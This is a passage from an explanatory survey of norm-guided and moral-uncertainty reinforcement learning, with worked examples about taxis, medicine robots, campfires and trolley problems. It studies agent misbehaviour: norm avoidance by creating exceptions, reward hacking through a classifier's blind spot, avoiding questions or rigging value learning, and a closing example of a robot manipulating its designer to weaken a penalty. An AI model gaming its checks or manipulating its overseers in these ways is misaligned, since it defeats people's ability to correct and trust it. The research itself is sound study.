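Both ways of combining the values gave identical results. After norm-guided training, the agent ate five-sixths fewer ghosts. The supervisor prevented nearly all the remaining violations, so the agent could have avoided them, which suggests that it had not finished learning. Using the supervisor without norm-guided training badly damaged play, because the agent had learned to rely on actions that the supervisor then blocked.

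Neufeld added a norm that permitted eating the blue ghost and retrained the agents, which then ate as many ghosts as the agent without norms. Adding the norm changed the penalties, so nobody had to redesign the reward.

In a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange ghost, the agents estimated Q-values from a few features of the game instead of storing a value for every state. The version that puts compliance first stayed at its starting point, where it couldn't violate anything. The weighted version ate few ghosts, but it still avoided blue ghosts when Neufeld permitted eating them. One of its features counted nearby ghosts of either colour together, so it couldn't learn a rule that depended on colour. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. The learner's state has to include whatever the norm depends on, even if a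 reasoner judges the norm correctly.

Neufeld acknowledges that the method mishandles some contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose a robot ought to wait, but if it pushes past someone, it ought to push gently. The reasoner derives that waiting is obligatory, so it prohibits both gentle and rough pushing and gives each a penalty of −1, which leaves the robot no incentive to push gently. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the norm system an action violates. The rule to help after a collision is easier to handle because the collision is already in the past. If the labels include "has knocked someone over", it is an ordinary conditional rule.

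The method also gives no penalty for breaking a norm that a stronger one overrides. It therefore correctly gives the parent no penalty for speeding to the hospital, but it also gives the robot that made two incompatible promises no penalty for breaking the less important one if it keeps the other.

### Creating exceptions on purpose

Alcaraz's 2026 system, π-NoCCHIO, builds on Neufeld's agent but replaces the theorem prover with arguments that attack a norm or each other. For example, the argument "this vehicle is a taxi" attacks the norm "don't stop on the road". The argument "there is a parking space nearby" defeats the taxi argument, so the norm applies again. The agent receives −1 for each violation and prioritises avoiding violations over the task.

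In a simulated 10 by 10 town, a taxi agent learned to collect a passenger from a parking space instead of the road. It scored 77, when the best possible score without violations was 79. It lost the 2 points by stepping back once and waiting, because its state didn't include exactly when the time of day would change.

In a second version of the town, the taxi lost no reward by waiting without a passenger. It had an excuse for speeding if it was carrying a passenger in the evening, because the passenger was then late. The agent learned to wait until evening before collecting the passenger, so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the Covid-19 lockdowns to get round the restrictions on going out. The agent had committed no violation, so a penalty for violations could not discourage this behaviour.

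To prevent this, Alcaraz's agent also learns how likely each action is to lead to an exception. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some alternative would have. It remembers this responsibility for the rest of the run. It first minimises violations, then its use of exceptions it is responsible for, and only then maximises reward.

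Alcaraz tested this on six small, deterministic problems. In one, a tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late and so excuses it from the speed limit. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems. The basic method succeeded in four, and the most elaborate version succeeded in all six.

The elaborate version excuses an agent that had a legitimate reason for creating the exception. For example, a household energy system might use less than its share to help its neighbours, which entitles it to buy from the national grid. The designer has to label the agent's legitimate goals so that the method can recognise such reasons. Alcaraz also defined correct behaviour using the same criteria that guided the design of the methods, so the perfect score shows that the method does what he intended, not that people would agree with its results.

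### Harm that the agent did not cause

Responsibility also matters when the penalty is for a bad outcome instead of a prohibited action. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, describes a camper who gets a reward of 10 for lighting a fire in a safe place, or 20 for lighting it in an unsafe place that is easier to reach. The unsafe fire burns down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. But a nearby pyromaniac will burn the forest down anyway.

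| Choice | Camping reward | Penalty for forest fire | Return | Return if only blame is penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't camp | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Camp safely | 10 | −100 | −90 | 10 |
| Camp unsafely | 20 | −100 | −80 | −80 |

The penalty for the fire is the same whatever the camper does, so it can't affect the decision, however large it is. An agent that maximises return learns to camp unsafely. The last column gives the returns if the camper is penalised only for a fire it is fully to blame for.

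To assign blame, Herlau first identifies the actual causes of the fire. The simplest test is whether the forest would have survived if the camper had acted differently. The pyromaniac would still have burned it down, so under this test the camper's act is wrongly ruled out as a cause. The theory of actual causation allows us to repeat the test with other causes held at different values. If the pyromaniac had done nothing, the forest would have burned with the unsafe campfire and survived without it, so the campfire counts as a cause. The pyromaniac's act counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

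The agent then has to learn which of these causes it can control. Herlau measures this by how much sooner an action makes the event happen:

$$B = 1 - \frac{T(s,a)}{T^{+}(s)}$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the expected number of steps until the event if the agent takes action $a$, and $T^{+}(s)$ is the longest delay the agent could have achieved. The agent's penalty is 100 times its highest blame for any single cause.

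This calculation also needs memory, because an agent that does something catastrophic and then behaves perfectly until the disaster arrives should still be to blame. The method therefore keeps track of the longest delay that was available earlier. If the agent instead returns to safety, the blame disappears, so a usually reckless driver isn't blamed for an accident that happens while they are driving carefully.

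In the experiment, the agent learned a blame of 0.989 for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act. It camped safely and had an average return of −90.008 on the original reward. An ordinary Q-learner camped unsafely and had a return of −80.

The example is small, and the designer supplied the causal model of the fire. The penalty still has to be large enough. A blame of 0.05 would lower the return by only 5, less than the 10 points the agent gains by camping unsafely.

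The formula may also assign more blame than many people would accept. Suppose the camper could telephone the police and delay the pyromaniac's fire from 10 steps to 40. If the camper puts up a tent instead, its blame for the pyromaniac's act is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75, and it loses 75. The formula treats failing to prevent a fire much like starting one, which moral philosophers have long disputed. Herlau acknowledges that the account of blame is rudimentary and leaves intention to future work.

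### Can a score for each step capture character?

Virtue ethics judges character as well as conduct. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that rules work badly in unfamiliar situations, while rewards compress different moral considerations into one number. They propose treating virtues as dispositions that belong to the whole policy and should persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

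One proposal is to measure a disposition in two stages. The evaluator first computes a trait score by averaging an indicator of virtue, which ranges from 0 to 1, over the states and actions that the policy produces. The evaluator then changes the circumstances, measures the score again, and divides the new score by the old one to get the retention ratio.

For example, suppose one medicine robot has a penalty of 9 for theft and another has a penalty of 12, and the indicator records whether each robot pays for the medicine. With the usual queue, both robots pay, so both score 1. If the queue grows until paying takes 15 steps, preventing theft requires a penalty of more than 11, so only the first robot steals. Its retention ratio is 0, while the second robot's is 1. If paying takes 25 steps, the second robot steals too.

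No amount of memory would reveal this difference in advance, because the two robots have identical records until the queue grows. The criticism is right on this point, since a longer history still records only what an agent has done, whereas a disposition concerns what the agent would do in other circumstances.

Penalties can still produce stable behaviour if the designer includes the length of the queue in the state and trains the robot on queues of every length. A penalty above 16 then prevents theft in all of them, as does a ban. This approach works only for changes the designer has thought to include, so testing the robot under other changes is still worthwhile.

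The proposed measures also have limits. The trait score is an average of scores for single steps, so a designer could use it as an ordinary reward. The retention ratio has to be read alongside the trait score, because a robot that is honest 10% of the time before and after the change has a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio also cannot distinguish an honest character from an enormous penalty, since both produce the same behaviour under every test.

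Ghasemi and Crowley present a research agenda and report no experiments of their own. One method they recommend, affinity-based reinforcement learning, penalises the policy instead of individual actions. The designer writes down a virtuous policy $\pi_0$, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $R$ is the return and $L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of $\pi_0$. In an earlier test based on the game *Papers, Please*, increasing $\lambda$ made the agent choose the honest action more often, whatever the risk of arrest. Unlike Svegliato and colleagues' exemplar principle, which forbids any action that no exemplar took, this method allows departures from $\pi_0$ at a price.

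Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any such method can avoid ultimately reducing ethics to a single reward. This one still trades virtue off against reward. The squared difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so the penalty for abandoning $\pi_0$ altogether is at most $\lambda$, and an agent would be dishonest if it could gain more than $\lambda$ that way.

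## What should the agent do when the labels may be wrong or people disagree?

The penalty weights calculated so far assume that the agent is penalised for every violation and nothing else. But classifiers trained on cases and text miss some violations and flag some innocent actions, and each kind of error changes which penalties work.

### How label errors limit the penalty

The following calculation does not come from a published source. Suppose a classifier flags theft by the medicine robot with probability $q$ and flags paying with probability $f$, independently on each trip. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per flag, stealing returns $16 - q\lambda$ on average, queuing and paying returns $8 - f\lambda$, and declining the errand returns 0. The robot queues and pays only if

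$$\frac{8}{q-f} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{8}{f}$$

| Chance of flagging theft ($q$) | Chance of flagging payment ($f$) | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8.9 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 80 | 20 (no penalty works) |

Missed thefts only raise the lower limit on the penalty, so a designer can make up for them with a larger one. False alarms create an upper limit, because they make declining the errand the policy with the fewest expected flags. The embedding theorem then guarantees that a large enough penalty will wrongly keep the robot at home.

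A penalty can make the robot pay only if the classifier flags theft more than twice as often as payment ($q > 2f$), because the task return is 16 for stealing and 8 for paying. If the queue grows until paying returns only 1, the classifier has to flag theft more than 16 times as often as payment. A classifier with $q = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ flags theft nine times as often, so a suitable penalty exists on a quiet day, but no penalty makes the robot pay on a very busy one.

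### Violations that the labels always miss

In this calculation the errors are random, so the robot can't tell which thefts will escape a penalty. A real classifier usually repeats its mistakes when it gets the same input. Suppose the pharmacy has ten shelves, and the classifier always recognises theft from nine of them but never from the tenth, which takes two extra steps to reach. If thieves chose shelves at random, the classifier would catch 90% of thefts. But a planner sends the robot to the tenth shelf, where stealing returns 14 and carries no penalty. Queuing still returns 8, so the robot steals however large the penalty is.

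Persistent false alarms can do less harm than random ones. If the classifier always flags payment at one counter and never at another, the robot pays at the second counter. It finds that counter through the same search that finds the unflagged theft.

This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent does well on an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and badly on the true reward itself. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the stand-in a proxy. By their definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

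$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. They prove that if an agent may choose at random between actions, the only way to avoid such a pair is for the two rewards to rank all policies identically, unless one of the rewards is the same for every policy.

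The medicine robot shows why this condition is strict. Suppose the correct penalty for theft is 12, and the designer uses that penalty with a classifier that makes random errors, with $q = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$.

| Policy | True return | Return with the classifier's penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Queue and pay | 8 | 6.8 |
| Steal | 4 | 5.2 |
| Decline the errand | 0 | 0 |
| Queue on 60% of trips, decline on 40% | 4.8 | 4.1 |

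Both rewards put the first three policies in the same order. But stealing scores higher than the mixed policy under the classifier's penalties and lower under the true reward. An exact planner isn't affected, since it always queues. A learner that is still improving could switch from the mixed policy to stealing and receive a higher reward under the classifier's penalties.

Skalse and colleagues made the definition strict because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through. They show that the result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, however, a safe and useful proxy always exists. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it also counts complicated good behaviour that earns little proxy reward and that an agent is unlikely to discover.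 A hackable reward also doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed rewards and found that optimising them led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition, which compares the agent with a base policy, such as the behaviour of ordinary customers. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on what the base policy does, but the two may differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. The pharmacy with ten shelves fits this definition. If ordinary customers always queue and pay, the classifier's penalties match the correct ones on everything those customers do, so checking the classifier against their behaviour would not reveal the problem. The robot then steals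 from the tenth shelf and gets a true return of 14 − 12 = 2, while the customers' policy gets 8.

The designer can look for blind spots in the agent's own behaviour instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed proxy, and proves that the best policy for the repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. This guarantee is useful if the reference policy is already acceptable. Skalse and colleagues advise designers to use a learned reward only to train a policy in a safe setting, and to validate the policy before deploying it. They also suggest using constraints instead of maximising a reward, but a constraint based on the same classifier would still permit theft from the same shelf.

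### When an agent gains by not asking

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) showed that an agent that maximises expected utility may have a reason not to ask whether an action is wrong, even when it is unsure. In the paper's example, Cake or Death, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right, with a utility of 1 per cake, or that killing people is right, with a utility of 1 per death. It can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also ask its programmer first, without losing any utility, and the answer will settle which is right.

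A badly designed agent evaluates its future actions by its present, undecided values, which make one cake worth 0.5 and three deaths worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking or killing, so asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. Killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. The error is easy to correct by having the agent value each outcome by what it will know after asking. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier forum post on the problem, then gives the value of asking as (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

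A subtler version of the problem remains after this correction. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will answer "cake", but its values change only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay undecided and causing three deaths is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question even though it already knows the answer. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would be eager to ask, and would even give up some utility to get the answer "cake".

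Armstrong compares the remedy to a rule of probability. A person who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today. Likewise, no action should change the agent's expectation of how probable it will later find each set of values:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\text{ is correct})\mid a\big] = P(u\text{ is correct})$$

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still expect to learn something, as long as it can't predict which way its values will move.

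The equation also has to hold given any fact about the world, such as "cakes are easier". Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which option is easier, and a reliable source is about to say that the harder one is right. "Cake" and "death" remain equally probable, so the original equation holds. But the news would lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would rather not hear it.

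Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent, and proposed another that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from $u$ to $v$, the agent receives a constant that cancels the expected gain or loss. For example, a medicine robot might think pushing in is fine today but will think it wrong after tomorrow's update. It would push in until the update, and would neither resist the update nor seek it. This indifference avoids manipulation, but gives the robot no reason to find out whether pushing in is wrong.

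*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) formally defines a learning process as "riggable" if the agent can push it in a chosen direction. An agent may do this even when it is sure to lose reward under every candidate reward function. A stronger safeguard is to make learning depend entirely on facts that the agent can't influence. The paper warns that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running.

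### Treating the true norm as a hidden fact

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the whole state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after each observation. In their model, the true ethical utility is part of the hidden state. The agent is therefore learning about an objective that never changes, so it can't make that objective easier by avoiding information.

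In their version of Cake or Death, baking earns 1 if cake is right, killing earns 3 if death is right, and everything else earns 0. If $b$ is the probability that cake is right, the three policies have these values:

| Policy | Value | Value at $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | $b$ | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | $3(1-b)$ | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | $b + 3(1-b)$ | 2 |

Asking is never worse than acting at once, because the agent loses nothing by asking and the answer is always true. The subtler problem also disappears, because in this model the answer can be "cake" only if cake is right. An agent that can predict that answer already knows that cake is right and bakes it.

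The result depends on how reliable the adviser is. At $b = 0.5$, asking is worth 1.8 if the adviser is right 90% of the time. If the adviser is right only 70% of the time, then after hearing "cake" the agent values baking at 0.7 and killing at 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so it kills whichever answer it hears. Advice that is right less than 75% of the time is worthless to this agent, mainly because killing carries no penalty when cake is right. If killing wrongly carried a penalty of 10, the undecided agent would value killing at −3.5 and would bake if it couldn't ask.

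The medicine robot shows how penalties and asking interact. Suppose the pharmacy may allow customers to take medicine from the shelf and receive a bill later. The robot thinks this is forbidden with probability $p$, and asking costs one step. If it is forbidden, asking avoids the penalty $\lambda$ but leaves the robot to queue, which returns 8 less. Asking is therefore better than taking the medicine at once if

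$$p\,(\lambda - 8) > 1$$

When $p$ is 10%, a robot takes the medicine without asking if the penalty is 12, but asks first if the penalty is 100. A large penalty makes a robot with a noisy classifier abandon its errand, while a robot that can get a clear answer needs only one more step.

### Burning Room

Abel and colleagues also tested a less abstract dilemma. A person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. It receives a reward of 10 for delivering the object by the short route and 6 for delivering it by the long route, which avoids the fire. If there is a fire, the long route leaves a 5% chance that the object burns, and the short route has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The penalty for losing the robot is 20 if the person values it more than the object and 5 otherwise.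 The penalty for asking is 0.5.

| Policy in a fire | Person values the robot more | Person values the object more |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then choose | 5.2 | 6.0 |

These are the paper's values, without discounting. The paper concludes that if there is a fire, the robot should ask, and if there isn't, it should take the short route. However, if the robot thinks that both preferences are equally likely, asking is worth 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long route. With these numbers, asking is best only if the robot is between about 63% and 97% sure that the person values the object more.

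The model is sound, but in this example the advice to ask depends on details that the paper doesn't settle. The paper's value of 5.7 for the long route leaves out the reward of −10 for a burnt object. Including it lowers the value to 5.2, which makes asking better at even odds, by 5.35 to 5.2. The paper also gets −11 for the short route by assuming that the object is lost if the robot is destroyed, but gets 6.5 by assuming that the person receives it anyway. If the object is lost in both cases, the short route is worth only −0.5 even when the object matters more. The long route is then always better, and the robot has no reason to ask.

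Abel and colleagues see an advantage in the agent's willingness to leave a question unanswered when finding the answer would do too much harm. It would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. This is reassuring only if the agent already thinks the experiments are probably very bad, because an agent nearly certain they were harmless would expect to lose little by performing them.

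Sven Neth (2025) raises two doubts about a related model, the Off-Switch Game, in which an AI agent defers to people because it is uncertain about their preferences. The agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The second doubt applies to learning a hidden ethical utility too, because a designer has to list the candidate utilities and say how people's answers depend on them. If the right utility isn't on the list, the agent can't learn it by asking questions. Solving a POMDP exactly is also intractable for all but small problems.

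### Several moral theories, one agent

An agent can ask a person when somebody knows the answer, but moral philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is correct, so asking one of them won't settle the question. Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. The designer can choose the credences or base them on a survey of the people concerned.

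The simplest method multiplies each theory's score by the agent's credence in it and adds the results. The agent can then maximise the sum like any other reward, but the sum depends on the scale of each theory. Suppose the medicine robot has 30% credence in a theory that penalises theft by 20, and 70% in one that doesn't penalise it. The expected penalty is 6, less than the 8 points that theft gains, so the robot steals. If the designer had set the first theory's penalty at 40, the expected penalty would be 12 and the robot would queue. If a theory includes only the claim that theft is wrong, there is no basis in it for choosing either number.

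Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its scale. They propose two voting methods:

- **Nash voting** gives each theory a separate learner with the same budget of votes for the episode. The learners vote for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting by credence.
- **Variance voting** doesn't let the learners vote tactically. It rescales each theory's Q-values so that all theories have the same typical spread, then adds them up by credence.

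The tests used small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can push a large man into the trolley's path or divert it towards two other people. With five people on the main track, the theories score the options like this:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
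| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise because no theory ranks it first or last, but Nash voting almost never chose it. Each learner used its whole vote budget on its favourite action, so the agent did what the theory with more credence preferred. For the same reason, the number of people in danger made no difference in a single dilemma. When a second dilemma with unknown stakes followed, the learners saved some votes for it, and the number of people in danger had somewhat more effect on the agent's choices.

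Variance voting does select the compromise, which is diverting. If this is the only decision and the credences are equal, the rescaled totals are 0.39 for diverting and −0.20 for each of the other two actions.

Variance voting's weakness is that adding an option that neither theory favours can change the outcome. Suppose the agent can only do nothing, so that five people are hit, or divert the trolley towards one person. If this is the only decision, variance voting diverts the trolley when utilitarianism has more than half the credence. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" option that scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Nearly all of utilitarianism's influence now goes towards opposing doomsday, and by the same formula the trolley is diverted only if utilitarianism's credence is above 89%. In their experiment, too, adding this option made the agent do nothing in many cases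 where it had diverted the trolley. Nash voting was unaffected.

They don't recommend either method for every case, and suggest choosing a method to suit the theories and the setting. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any deterministic voting system must let one voter dictate the result, choose an action when every voter prefers another, or let irrelevant options affect the result. Variance voting has the third fault, so it would be a poor choice for a robot whose list of actions often changes. They suspect that Nash voting has the second. They add that experts might be able to supply a common scale after all.

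### Ranked theories and stolen insulin

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, rank moral theories, allowing ties, instead of giving them credences. Their planner uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, a procedure that involves imagining looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. For example, a company that makes beauty products may regret not having researched a drug that could have saved lives. If it had tried the research and failed, it would have less to regret, because it would have taken a reasonable risk.

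The planner turns this regret into a number:

1. It takes each policy and lists the ways that events could unfold.
2. It counts an objection to an outcome if, by one of the theories, another policy could have led to something better and was also expected to do better.
3. It cancels the objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy that was chosen.
4. It multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of objections and adds up the results.

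The total is the policy's non-acceptability, and the planner picks the policy with the lowest.

The test case is an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but taking it would put her at risk. In a simplified version, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. With a utility of −10 for each death, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has −5.

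Suppose the planner compares only these two plans and uses only utilitarianism. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because whenever Hal dies, stealing could have saved both people and was expected to do better. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 0 even though Carla may die, because waiting was expected to be worse.

The full experiment had more choices. Hal could be caught on the way, turn back, or leave money for Carla. Kolker and colleagues tried several sets of theories:

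| Theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's wellbeing, ranked equally | Steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's wellbeing ranked first | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's wellbeing ranked first | Steals | 0 |
| Both ranked equally with a ban on stealing | Steals | 0.237 |
| Hal's wellbeing ranked equally with a ban on stealing without compensation, Carla's ranked lower | Steals and leaves as much money as he can | 0.147 |

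A total above 0 indicates a moral dilemma, in which every policy faces at least one objection. Unlike a planner with strict constraints, this planner still recommends a policy. The ranking strongly affects which policy it recommends. If Carla is ranked first, no benefit to Hal can justify any risk to her, whereas ranking Hal first justifies risking her life for any chance of saving him.

Kolker and colleagues say that compensation caused the fall from 0.237 to 0.147. But in that run they also ranked Carla's wellbeing below Hal's, and this change alone had reduced the total from 0.109 to 0 when there was no rule about stealing. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compensation.

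They also deal with an agent that does good deeds forever and never finishes its job, such as an investment system that gives to charity until its owner is bankrupt. Their planner sets a limit on the expected cost of reaching the goal and discards any policy that exceeds it. The experiment had only 286 combinations of state and time. They recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, because they expect its time and memory requirements to grow exponentially.

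### Whose labels, and for how long?

With both voting and ranking, someone still has to choose the theories. Kolker and colleagues give that choice to the stakeholders who must approve the system, who may be its owners, its regulators or the people it affects. Abel and colleagues ask who should teach an agent and how to handle teachers who disagree. One person could do all the teaching and take responsibility for the agent, or the agent could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them. If the medicine robot's only teacher is its owner, who benefits when it jumps the queue, the customers it delays have no say.

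Collecting more labels corrects mistakes but doesn't resolve disagreement. If labellers agree about the norm and each applies it correctly 70% of the time, a majority of 11 independent labellers is right about 92% of the time. But if 60% of people sincerely think that pushing in is wrong and 40% don't, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the split. The designer still has to decide how to turn that split into a penalty. Suppose pushing in gains the robot 6 points over queuing, and the penalty is 8. With the majority label, the robot loses the full 8 for pushing in, so it queues, but with the average label it loses 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so it pushes in. A majority can also overrule the people who are harmed most. If frail customers are a tenth of the labellers and the only ones who object to a robot brushing past them, the majority label for brushing past them will be "acceptable".

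An agent that chooses whom to ask can also influence the answer. Armstrong lists several ways, such as approaching particular people, asking them when they are tired, and asking leading questions. The hidden-utility model prevents this only if it correctly represents how each person's answers depend on the circumstances.

Labels can also go out of date. Suppose the pharmacy begins to let customers take medicine and pay later, but the classifier still flags this as theft. The robot keeps queuing and loses 8 points per trip, and nobody complains because queuing breaks no rule. Since the robot never takes the medicine from the shelf, it will never learn from its own experience that the rule has changed. A new prohibition is easier to notice, because the robot breaks it in front of people who may object.

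Abel and colleagues' model could handle changing norms if its hidden utility could change over time. Suppose the pharmacy's rule has a 5% chance of changing each month, the penalty is 12, and the robot considers one trip at a time. If the pharmacist said that taking the medicine is allowed, the robot asks again in the seventh month, when the chance that it is now forbidden first exceeds 25%. If the pharmacist said that it is forbidden, the robot asks again in the third month. It checks a prohibition sooner because obeying one that is out of date loses 8 points per trip, while relying on an out-of-date permission loses only 12 − 8 = 4. With a penalty of 24, the robot would recheck the permission in the second month.

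Ecoffet and Lehman propose training the agent in simulation under many different credences, so that the designer can change them after deployment without retraining it. But an agent that can influence these changes may have a reason to do so. For example, the robot might learn to complain about long queues if it plans far enough ahead and its complaints could persuade the designer to lower the penalty for pushing in.
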